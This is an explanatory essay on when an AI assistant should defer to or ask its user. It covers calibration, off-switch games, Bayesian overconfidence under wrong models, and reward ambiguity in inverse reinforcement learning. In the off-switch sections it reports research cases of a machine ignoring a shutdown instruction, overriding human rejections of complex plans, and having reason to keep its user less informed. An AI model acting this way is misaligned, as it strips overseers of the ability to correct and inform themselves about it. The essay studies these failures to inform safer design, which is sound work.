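### What wrong confidence costs

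Suppose the email assistant assigns a probability of 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.90, and asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.5. The assistant sends the reply without asking because it expects a payoff of 9.7. Sending actually yields 7 on average, while asking would have yielded 8.5. The false confidence therefore lowers the user's average payoff by 1.5 per decision, three times the reduction from asking.

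Too much doubt again does less harm than too little, because an unnecessary question loses at most the penalty for asking, while leaving out a necessary one can lose far more. If the right probability were 0.5, sending would lose 5 on average and asking would earn 4.5, a difference of 9.5. So a designer who suspects overconfidence has good reason to make the assistant ask even when it states a higher probability. If more than one in six of its 0.99 estimates should have been 0.90, it does better on average by asking every time it states 0.99.

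Miscalibration does no harm in this decision if the assistant's confidence stays on the same side of the threshold for acting. If that threshold is above 0.95, an assistant that claims 0.95 confidence when 0.90 is right asks either way.

### Irreversible mistakes, delay and repetition

If a bad reply would drive the client away for good, a loss of 500 instead of 20, the assistant should keep asking until $p$ reaches 0.999. Such confidence is also much harder to check, because a designer needs about 3,000 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an assistant errs less than once in a thousand cases. Few designers will have that many examples of a rare and serious decision, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask by default before making one.

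If the user can recall a bad reply within a minute, with a penalty of only 2, the threshold drops to 0.75. Acting is then partly a way of asking, though correcting the assistant also takes effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count both corrections and questions when they measure the burden on the user. They also test a variant in which the assistant's answer is final.

The cost of a question includes the time spent waiting for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the cost of interrupting someone, the cost of their time in answering and the cost of delay. In their model, a person is available in each period with probability $a$, so an answer takes $1/a$ periods on average. If each period of delay costs $w$ and the assistant has nothing else to do, the full cost of asking is

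$$c = \text{interruption} + \text{answering} + \frac{w}{a}$$

Suppose interrupting the user and getting an answer carry a combined penalty of 0.5, each hour of delay adds 0.25, and the user is available in any given hour with probability 0.25. The average wait is four hours, so a question carries a total penalty of 1.5, and the email assistant should stop asking once its confidence reaches 0.925. If the assistant has four hours of other work to do before it can send the reply, it can ask at the start and work while it waits. The question then delays the reply by only about 1.3 hours on average, which reduces the total penalty to about 0.8 and raises the threshold to 0.96. Wang and colleagues show more generally that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier.

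An agent can also look for the answer itself, for example in old emails. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. Suppose the records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and each search has a 0.5 chance of finding it if they do. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30, the second with probability 0.21 if the first fails, and the third with probability 0.14 if both fail. The agent should ask once another search is no longer worthwhile. It can keep searching while the question is pending and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

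When several agents rely on one person for answers, each question also delays the other agents. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that is applied to each agent separately can always identify whose question the person should answer first. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% below that of three common rules for when to ask.

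Repetition also makes asking early more valuable when mistakes would go unnoticed. Suppose ten similar replies are due and one answer would settle all of them. If the assistant would never find out that a reply was unwelcome, asking once prevents an average loss of $200(1-p)$, so it should ask if $p$ is below 0.9975. If the user would complain after the first bad reply, asking prevents only the loss on that reply, and the threshold returns to 0.975.

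### Three assumptions behind the off-switch result

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax, one at a time, three assumptions behind the proof that an uncertain machine will defer: the game lasts one round, the human is rational, and feedback is free. They find that the machine can then stop being corrigible.

In their first example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the machine has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. With only one round, the machine would have nothing to gain by staying on. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the instruction, do nothing for a round and then propose the second action, which might be good. This happens partly because the human can only approve an action or shut the machine down. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third response, "wait", which rejects the action but leaves the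 machine on. A rational human who saw any value in the other action would choose "wait", so the machine can infer from a shutdown instruction that staying on is pointless.

The repair works only if the human is rational, which is less plausible in a longer game where the machine may propose plans that cover many rounds. People may reject some good plans, perhaps one in ten, and a machine that accounts for this will sometimes override them. Since long plans are harder to judge, the machine would have most reason to override people on its most complicated plans. A machine made to assume that people are always right would remain deferential, but it would treat approval of a subtly harmful plan as proof that the plan was good.

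Freedman and Gleave suggest that the machine could ask only about small, simple steps. A reader commented on their post that a person can't always judge small steps safely, giving the example of someone who has to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection. The objection is strong because the person can easily inspect each bit and still have no idea what the whole message will do.

Asking about small steps also means asking more questions, which matters when each question carries a penalty. If a task worth 10 takes 100 steps and the penalty is 0.5 per question, asking at every step brings a total penalty of 50. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate, and conclude that it would be practically useless. The best robot would sometimes act without asking, although it would still stop if told to.

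They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. When the machine fails in their examples, it usually pauses or gathers more information, and it is unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that leaving the machine on does no harm.

### When the machine knows something the human does not

A machine can have a reason to act without asking even if asking takes no time or effort and the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues introduced the partially observable off-switch game, in which the human and the machine each have information that the other may lack.

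Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which type it wrote. It can run the code, drop it or ask the user whether to run it, but it cannot tell the user which type it is. Dropping the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

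| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user on version 1.0 expects approving to yield −1 on average, so she refuses. A user on version 2.0 expects it to yield 2 on average, so she approves. Always asking therefore earns an average of 1 across both systems.

The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. As before, the user refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The four equally likely outcomes are now 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. The average improves because legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where it works well. The user would have blocked it there because she could not rule out modern code. This gain of 3 outweighs the loss of 1 when legacy code fails on version 2.0.

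If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had written, she could approve exactly the code that works. Always asking would then earn 2 on average, more than the 7/4 from running legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal whenever the machine can pass on everything it has observed. It is also optimal when the human already knows everything relevant that the machine knows.

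These results might suggest that better-informed humans always get more deference, but Garber and colleagues give a counterexample. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two types of code, A and B:

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on 2.0. The assistant then does best by always asking, which earns 1 on average. If she sees the full number, they do best when she refuses only on 1.0 and the assistant asks about type B but runs type A without asking, which earns 4/3 on average.

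The assistant asks less because the user's veto is now less useful for type A. At first, her veto blocked both the loss of 2 on version 1.1 and the gain of 1 on version 1.0. With the full version number, she approves on 1.1 because type B works well there. If the assistant asked about type A, she would allow the loss and block only the gain.

Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant offers to fix bugs in a user's code. The user knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees whether there are few, some or many bugs. A fix always helps a novice, but it helps an expert only when there are many bugs. The best policy is to act unasked when there are many bugs and to ask otherwise. If the assistant cannot tell "some" from "many", it does better to act in both cases and ask only when there are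 few. It then asks in a third of cases instead of two-thirds, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Limited communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which an assistant always defers if it can't send an informative message. If it can choose between two messages, it rarely defers, and if it can choose between three, it always defers again.

So the frequency of deference is a poor measure of safety. A designer who relied on it would prefer to hide the second digit of the version number from the user, because the assistant would then always ask. But the user's average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1. It is better to check whether the human has the information to use a veto well. Garber and colleagues show that this matters even more if the human draws no conclusions from what the assistant does. Then giving her more information can lower the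 payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

An assistant may still have reason to defer more than the best joint policy does, because that policy is best only for the payoffs in the model, and Garber and colleagues note that these may leave out some of what people care about. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi therefore makes deference a separate objective with strict priority over the task reward, and proves that such an agent is corrigible in one round of the partially observable game. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always asked would earn 0.75 less than the best joint policy if it could not describe its code, but 0.25 more if it could. A machine that can explain what it knows may therefore lose much less by deferring strictly.

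### When preferences change every round

So far, the user's goal has stayed the same while the assistant learned about it. In the repeated assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's preference can change every round. The human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the assistant observes.

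Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove how quickly their algorithms approach 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. Writing $r_t$ for the reward in round $t$ and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ for the strategies of the human and the assistant, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big)\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H,\pi_A) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

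With their algorithms, this shortfall grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code for signalling changes of strategy, it grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds average 0.1 and 0.01 per round.

The guarantee allows preferences to change in any order, as long as the order does not depend on what the players do. It fails if an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier play. In one simple game with three possible preferences and two human actions, any pair of learners can fall short of the best fixed strategies by at least one-sixth of a point per round, however long they play. The guarantee therefore does not cover users whose tastes shift in response to the assistant's suggestions. It also requires the assistant to see how well each round went, which is difficult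 in tasks where users rarely say how satisfied they were.

The user's preference may change from round to round, so the assistant must not carry over a belief about what the user wanted last time. Suppose it instead treats every choice as evidence about one fixed preference, starting from even odds and using the noisily rational model with $\beta = 2$. After two matching choices, it would be 98% confident, which is above the 0.975 threshold. The email assistant would then stop asking, even if the user's next preference had nothing to do with the last two.

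Ananthakrishnan and colleagues design an assistant that learns, separately for each human action, which response has earned the most, without keeping such a belief. It can carry this knowledge from round to round but must be ready to revise it, because the human sometimes changes which action signals which preference. Their algorithm for the human keeps these changes rare, which gives the assistant time to adapt.

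## How does a learner become certain, and can it become certain of something false?

The email assistant that reached 98% confidence after two matching choices was wrong because its model of the user was wrong, even though its arithmetic was correct. Statisticians have worked out when a posterior gathers on the truth as data accumulate, which they call posterior concentration. They have also found that when no hypothesis on the learner's list is true, the learner usually still becomes certain.

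### When belief gathers on the truth

Suppose the assistant writes short replies and the user approves or rejects each one. The assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the user likes short replies and approves 90% of them, or she prefers long replies and approves only 20% of the short ones. Each approval multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each rejection divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the first hypothesis is true, ten replies will typically bring nine approvals and one rejection. The odds are then about 95,000 to 1, so the assistant is nearly certain of the correct hypothesis.

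The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a general version of this in 1949, and Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof. Let $\theta_0$ be the true hypothesis and $B$ any neighbourhood of it, however small. As the number of observations grows,

$$P(\theta \in B \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) \to 1$$

The theorem assumes that:

- the observations are independent and all follow the distribution that $\theta_0$ predicts
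- no two hypotheses predict the same distribution, which makes $\theta$ identifiable
- $\theta_0$ lies outside a set of possible exceptions, to which the prior gives probability zero

The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian learner expects its future belief, on average, to equal its present belief. A bounded quantity with this property must converge. Since unlimited data would reveal $\theta_0$, the belief can only converge on $\theta_0$.

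Under the last assumption, Doob's theorem holds even for a prior that puts all its weight on one hypothesis, although the learner is then wrong whenever anything else is true. Miller replies that this is a fault of the prior, and that with a sensible prior over finitely many unknown numbers, the exceptions have zero volume. He grants that no one can use the theorem to determine whether a particular value is an exception. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot uses the result to object to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Because the theorem holds from the learner's own point of view, the learner must be sure in advance that it will reach the truth, which Belot considers a form of arrogance. The objection matters for a machine that learns goals, because the machine's forecast that it will end up right is no evidence that its list of goals is adequate.

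Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 gives a guarantee for a particular truth. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis $P_\theta$ predicts data that really follow $P_0$:

$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_x P_0(x) \ln \frac{P_0(x)}{P_\theta(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P_\theta$ from the true distribution $P_0$ is the average log-probability lost per observation by predicting with $P_\theta$ instead of $P_0$. It is zero only when the two agree. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states the theorem for independent draws from a $P_0$ that belongs to the model. The prior must give positive probability to the hypotheses within any positive divergence of $P_0$, however small. There must also be statistical tests that distinguish $P_0$ from every hypothesis outside a chosen neighbourhood of it, with error rates that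 shrink to zero. The posterior then concentrates on that neighbourhood.

For a short list of distinct hypotheses, these conditions require only that the truth is on the list and has a prior probability above zero. They are much harder to meet when the unknown is something like the shape of an arbitrary curve. Kleijn describes a result by David Freedman that, in such settings, posteriors that converge to the truth are the exception in a certain topological sense. Kleijn takes this to show that the choice of prior matters, not that Bayesian learning is hopeless.

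The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape of the belief as it narrows. If a model has finitely many parameters, varies smoothly with them and contains the truth, and if the prior is positive around the truth, the posterior approaches a bell curve:

$$\theta \mid X_1, \dots, X_n \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\; \frac{1}{n\, I(\theta_0)}\right)$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the best-fitting value and $I(\theta_0)$, the Fisher information, measures how much one observation reveals. For a user who approves 60% of drafts, the standard deviation of the learner's belief about her approval rate is about 4.9 percentage points after 100 drafts and 0.49 after 10,000. The theorem also implies that a 95% credible interval, a range holding 95% of the posterior, contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, so the learner's growing confidence is calibrated.

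### When every hypothesis is wrong

Now suppose the user wants short replies to colleagues and long replies to clients. She approves every short reply to a colleague and rejects every one to a client, and 60% of her email goes to colleagues. The assistant still considers only the 90% and 20% hypotheses, and it ignores who the recipient is. After 60 approvals in 100 drafts, the odds are

$$\frac{0.9^{60} \times 0.1^{40}}{0.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40}} = \frac{4.5^{60}}{8^{40}} \approx 1{,}173$$

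to 1 in favour of the 90% hypothesis. The assistant is 99.9% sure of a hypothesis that is wrong by 30 percentage points.

It gets there because Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other. The 90% hypothesis has a divergence of 0.311 from the user's real behaviour, and the 20% hypothesis a divergence of 0.382. Both predict badly, but the first loses less. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows, on average, by the difference between the two divergences with every draft:

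$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \text{odds}_n] = \ln \text{odds}_0 + n\,\big[D(P_0 \,\|\, P_{20\%}) - D(P_0 \,\|\, P_{90\%})\big] = 0.0707\,n$$

Since the log-odds grow in a straight line, the odds themselves grow exponentially:

| Drafts | Approvals | Odds for the 90% hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| 100 | 60 | 1,173 to 1 |
| 200 | 120 | 1.4 million to 1 |
| 1,000 | 600 | $5 \times 10^{30}$ to 1 |

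More data makes this worse. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, in models with finitely many parameters, the influence of a wrong prior fades as data accumulate, but extra data generally cannot repair a model that leaves out the process that produced the data.

Whether the error does harm depends on how the assistant acts on it. Suppose a good reply is again worth 10 and a bad one −20, and asking a question reduces the payoff by 2.5. The assistant should ask about a draft unless the draft is more than 87.5% likely to be welcome. Once convinced of the 90% hypothesis, it sends short replies without asking and expects an average payoff of 7, but the true average is −2. Asking would have averaged 3.5. Because the assistant no longer asks, it also stops receiving the approvals and rejections that could have exposed the problem, so it may not find out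 unless someone complains about the bad replies.

A less certain assistant would do better here, however much data it had seen. If it stayed at 57% for the first hypothesis and 43% for the second, its forecast of an approval would be $0.57 \times 0.9 + 0.43 \times 0.2$, or about 60%, which is correct. Bayes' rule moves it away from this mixture because the rule concentrates probability on the single best hypothesis on the list.

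Chance also strongly affects which wrong hypothesis the assistant favours. The figure of 1,173 assumes exactly 60 approvals, but the log-odds after 100 drafts have a standard deviation of 17.6 around their average of 7.1. With 59 approvals the odds are 33 to 1 for the 90% hypothesis, and with 57 they are 40 to 1 for the 20% hypothesis. The assistant stays unsure only if there are exactly 58 approvals. So in about 93% of samples it ends up at least 97% sure of one of two wrong hypotheses, and in 38% of all samples it favours the worse one. With 10,000 drafts it would almost always favour the better one, because the average grows in proportion to $n$ and the standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

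If the user approved about 58.03% of drafts, the two hypotheses would be equally far from the truth and the log-odds would not grow on average. They would wander up and down like a random walk, and the assistant would pass from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that a posterior under a wrong model ends up confined to a set that may contain several points, and gave an example in which it never settles within that set.

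Scientists have run into this problem. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) examines why Bayesian methods give suspiciously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. It finds that when the candidate models are almost equally wrong, the method tends to give one a high probability and the rest very little. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same pattern in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed little difference between them. A posterior of 99.9% is therefore weak evidence that a machine has understood someone, unless the machine has also checked how well its most probable hypothesis predicts that person's behaviour. In the email assistant's case, this check would easily reveal the mismatch, since the assistant expects 90 approvals and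 gets 60.

### How close is close enough?

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very large models. It proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, provided the prior puts enough weight near them and the model is not too complex. The closest hypothesis is sometimes good enough. For example, a learner that fits a curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the right curve under suitable conditions. A goal learner might likewise be wrong about how people make mistakes and still be right about what they want, although some errors in its model of people can distort the goal it infers.

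Even when the learner's best estimate is right, its confidence may not be. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that under a wrong model the posterior still approaches a bell curve, but generally one of the wrong width. For a single parameter, the model's own calculation gives a variance of $1/(nV)$, while the estimate really varies from sample to sample with variance

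$$\frac{J}{nV^2}$$

Here $V$ is the curvature of the divergence at its lowest point, and $J$ is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood there. When the model is right, $J = V$, so the two variances are equal.

For example, say the assistant uses the user's edits to estimate the average reply length she wants. It assumes that the edited lengths have a standard deviation of 10 words, but the true standard deviation is 20. After 100 edits, its 95% credible interval extends about 2 words either side of the estimate, when it should extend about 4. Such intervals contain the right average only 67% of the time. After 10,000 edits, the intervals are ten times narrower and still contain it only 67% of the time. If the true standard deviation were 5 words, the intervals would be too wide and would contain the right average more than 99.9% of the time.

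A posterior may also take a very long time to reach the closest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) gave a Bayesian learner a standard regression problem in which only 4 of 50 possible predictors mattered. About half the data points were noisy and the rest lay exactly on the correct line, but the learner assumed equal noise everywhere. One of its available models had the correct line and the correct average noise. But as data came in, the learner moved to more complicated models that predicted worse, and it overestimated how good its predictions were. It recovered only after seeing a lot of data, and it needed much more with 100 possible predictors than with 50. Without the misleadingly easy points on the line, it did very well.

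They attribute the failure to the difference between a single hypothesis and a mixture of many. An average of many complicated models could represent some data points as much less noisy than others, which no single model on the list could do. The mixture therefore assigned high probability to the data even though most of its members were far from the truth. The experiment uses finite samples and a deliberately awkward arrangement of data, so it does not prove that the learner would stay wrong forever. It does show that, at realistic sample sizes, it is not safe to assume the posterior will find the closest hypothesis.

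### Different goals that imply the same behaviour

A learner can also remain uncertain however much data it sees, if several hypotheses predict the data equally well. Doob's theorem requires that any two hypotheses make different predictions, but different reward functions often predict the same data.

A woman walks to her office every day, sometimes through a park and sometimes along the high street. One reward function gives her 10 for reaching the office. Another gives her 6 for entering the park and 4 for then reaching the office, or 10 for reaching the office by the high street. Every walk is worth 10 under both, so both predict the same choices, whether she is perfectly or noisily rational. A machine whose prior gives the first reward function an 80% probability will therefore still be 80% sure of it after watching a million walks.

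The difference matters as soon as the machine can do something new. On her day off, it could drive her to the park and leave her there. That trip is worth 0 under the first reward function and 6 under the second. If the machine had kept only the more probable reward function, it would rule out the trip, and its confidence in doing so would come entirely from its prior.

The general pattern has the name potential shaping. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any number attached to each state $s$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. The new reward function

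$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. Along any path the discounted bonuses cancel, apart from one amount that depends on where the path starts and, if the path ends, one that depends on where and when it ends. If $\Phi$ is zero at every ending, the ranking of the available plans stays the same.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this is essentially the only ambiguity in a standard noisily rational model with known dynamics and a known discount factor, and that no amount of data about the same behaviour removes it. The ambiguity is large, because with 1,000 states there are 1,000 numbers to choose freely. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also does not determine the rewards of situations the person never reaches. According to *Partial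 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the remaining ambiguity can change which plan is best if the machine plans with a different discount factor from the one behind the observed behaviour.

In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) proved a concentration theorem for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that accounts for this. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if every demonstration is as likely under one as under the other. The theorem shows that the posterior concentrates on the set of reward functions equivalent to the true one, but not how it divides its weight within that set.

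The assumptions are strong. The possible reward functions must form a closed, bounded set, and the prior must give some probability to reward functions arbitrarily close to the true one. The method also learns how goals produce behaviour from training tasks with known reward functions. These tasks must cover the range of possible goals and supply unlimited data. Known reward functions are plausible in the medical example, where doctors' notes may record what a treatment was for, but they are harder to get for an assistant whose users have never written down what they want.

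A different kind of evidence helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that watching people with the same reward function but suitably different discount rates, or in suitably different surroundings, can determine the reward up to a constant. The learner would learn more from seeing the woman on her day off, or from asking whether she likes the park, than from watching her walk to work another million times.

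### Slower updating, forgetting and extra hypotheses

Identifiability calls for new evidence, but false certainty under a wrong model calls for a change in how the learner updates or in what it considers. One common change is to raise the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1, known as the learning rate:

$$P_w(\theta \mid X) \propto P(\theta)\,P(X \mid \theta)^w$$

Statisticians call this tempering. With $w = 0.1$, each draft counts for a tenth of its usual weight, so after 60 approvals in 100 drafts the odds for the 90% hypothesis are about 2 to 1 instead of 1,173 to 1. But a fixed $w$ only delays false certainty, because the log-odds still grow linearly with the number of drafts. After 1,000 drafts with the same approval rate, the odds reach 1,173 to 1.

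Tempering also delays certainty when the model is right. If the user does approve 90% of drafts, ordinary updating typically reaches 99% confidence after about four drafts, while tempered updating takes about forty. Tempering is better suited to correcting credible intervals of the wrong width. In the example of reply lengths, $w = 0.25$ would give the intervals exactly the right width. Jewson notes that when there are several parameters, a single $w$ cannot in general correct the intervals for all of them at once.

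Choosing $w$ is difficult because the best value depends on how the model is wrong. One proposal is to pick it by checking whether the fitted model could have produced the observed data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a basic regression model this check cannot distinguish between values of $w$.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose $w$ with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order and measures how badly a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the current tempered posterior, predicts the next observation, averaged over the possible draws. It then picks the $w$ with the lowest total loss. Because SafeBayes scores hypotheses individually, a value of $w$ cannot score well by mixing hypotheses into a prediction that none of them would make alone. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes did far better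 than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and slightly worse when it was right.

SafeBayes would not help the email assistant, however. The closest hypothesis on the assistant's list is the 90% one, and a random draw from the posterior predicts best on average when the posterior has already concentrated on that hypothesis. SafeBayes would therefore not systematically slow the updating. It helps a learner that fails to find the best hypothesis on its list, whereas the assistant has no good hypothesis on its list. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot fix some problems of misspecification.

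Another approach is for the assistant to forget old evidence gradually. If it shrinks its log-odds by 5% before adding each new observation, it has an effective memory of about 20 drafts. The log-odds then level off at an average of $0.0707/0.05 = 1.41$, or about 4 to 1. But they vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 5.6, so roughly 60% of the time the assistant would still be more than 95% sure of one of the two wrong hypotheses.

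Forgetting helps when people change. Suppose a user approves 90% of 100 drafts and then switches to approving 20%. An assistant that forgets would typically change its mind after about 12 more drafts, compared with 84 for one that remembers everything. But forgetting can prevent the assistant from learning when hypotheses are hard to tell apart. Suppose the user approves 60% of drafts and the assistant must decide whether the rate is 60% or 50%. An assistant that remembers everything typically reaches 99% confidence after about 230 drafts. With 5% forgetting, the odds level off at around 1.5 to 1, so the assistant never learns which rate is right.

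Tempering and forgetting together keep the original assistant's confidence moderate. With $w = 0.1$ and 5% forgetting, its odds would mostly stay between 1 to 3 and 3.5 to 1. But if the 90% hypothesis were true, the odds would settle at around 10 to 1, and no amount of evidence would raise them much further.

The designer can also add the hypothesis that the user approves 60% of drafts. Suppose the assistant gives this hypothesis 1% of its prior and divides the rest equally between the other two. It starts out 49.5 times less likely than the 90% hypothesis but gains an average of 0.311 in log-odds per draft, so on average it becomes the more likely of the two after about 13 drafts. After 60 approvals in 100 drafts, it is more than 600 billion times as likely.

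The designer need not guess the 60% in advance. A catch-all hypothesis that treats every approval rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would overtake after about 15 drafts on average. When the 90% hypothesis is right, the extra possibility does little harm:

| Method | Odds for the 90% hypothesis over the 20% one after 60 approvals in 100 | Typical drafts to reach 99% confidence if the 90% hypothesis is true |
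|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 1,173 to 1 | about 4 |
| Tempering, $w = 0.1$ | 2 to 1 | about 40 |
| Forgetting 5% per draft | about 4 to 1 on average, with wide swings | 4 to 5 |
| Extra 60% hypothesis, 1% prior | 1,173 to 1, but the 60% hypothesis is far ahead of both | about 5 |

On these numbers, the extra hypothesis is the best remedy. The assistant ends up certain of something true, and since 60% is below its threshold of 87.5%, it resumes asking about its drafts. But the hypothesis describes only how often the user approves short replies, not what she wants. A hypothesis that included the recipient would let the assistant write short replies to colleagues and long ones to clients without asking. If it predicted each decision correctly with 95% probability, it too could start at 1% and would become the most probable hypothesis after about five drafts.

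Adding hypotheses helps only if one of them comes close to how the data arise. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, adding predictors slowed the learner's recovery because the extra models were no closer to the truth than the ones it already had. A catch-all over approval rates would also be little help if a user's standards depend on her mood, her moods last for days, and the assistant treats each decision as independent. The assistant would learn her average approval rate but underestimate how many bad replies can arrive in a row.

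## Which mistakes about human behaviour produce false confidence?

A learner can become certain of a false goal even when the true one is among those it considers. It infers goals from behaviour using a model of how people act, and that model may be wrong. Nobody has an accurate formula for how goals produce behaviour. People care less about the distant future, misjudge how the world works, overlook options and sometimes act differently because someone is watching. Some of these habits barely affect what a learner infers, but others can reverse its conclusion.

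### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the usual human models tolerate. They consider a robot with unlimited observations and ask whether the reward function it infers must have the same best plans as the person's real one. A stricter test is whether it must rank all plans, good and bad, in the same order. For a robot that assumes a noisily rational human, the answers are:

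| What the robot gets wrong | Same best plans guaranteed? | Same ranking of all plans guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| The rationality parameter $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the commonest | Yes | No |
| How much the person discounts the future | No | No |
| How actions change the world | No | No |

A robot that assumes people never make mistakes has no guarantee under any error at all.

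Choices depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the reward, so an error in $\beta$ changes the size of the inferred reward differences but not the ranking. A robot that thinks a person is twice as reliable as she is will infer differences half as large as the real ones. With limited data, it can still be overconfident, as in the memo example. It also misjudges the stakes. The email assistant would estimate the loss from a bad reply at 10 instead of 20, so with a penalty of 0.5 per question, it would stop asking at 95% confidence instead of 97.5%.

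An error in the discount factor can change how a robot ranks a person's options. Suppose the woman who walks to work gets a reward of 10 for reaching the office by the high street, which takes one step. The park route takes two steps, with a reward of 0 for entering the park and 12 for reaching the office. She discounts the second step by a factor of 0.90, so the park route is worth 10.8 to her and she usually takes it. The robot assumes a factor of 0.91. One reward function that then fits her behaviour perfectly assigns −91 to entering the park and 111.87 to reaching the office that way, because $-91 + 0.91 \times 111.87 = 10.8$. With her real discount factor, the same rewards make the park route worth only 9.68, which is less than the 10 for the high street, so a robot that planned for her with this reward function and the correct factor would choose the high street.

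*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a similar three-state example to explain a general theorem. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all plans identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 from the true one, which makes it no better than an arbitrary one.

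The same is true of errors about how actions change the world. On a slippery floor, where a step to the right may also carry someone diagonally, two reward functions can both give an average reward of 1 for trying to move right. On a dry floor, one of them rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. A robot that watches someone on a slippery floor but believes the floor is dry can therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants.

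Small errors in the observed behaviour can do this too. Suppose the woman prefers the park slightly and takes it on 50.5% of days, but the robot estimates 49.5%. The robot then infers the opposite preference, a distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen under any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. Excluding very small reward functions does not prevent it, because penalties and refunds that cancel out can make a reward function large without affecting anyone's choices. But this failure does little harm by itself, since someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing if the robot picks the wrong route.

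### Why small errors are often harmless

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins with a similar worst case. When actions are continuous, it is possible to construct, for any set of observations, a hypothetical human who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong. This human has an extra tendency to take exactly the actions in the data, but not the ones right next to them. Real people are unlikely to behave like this, since a driver who often turns the wheel by 31.2 degrees will presumably also turn it by 31.3.

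Their main result excludes such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best. Then

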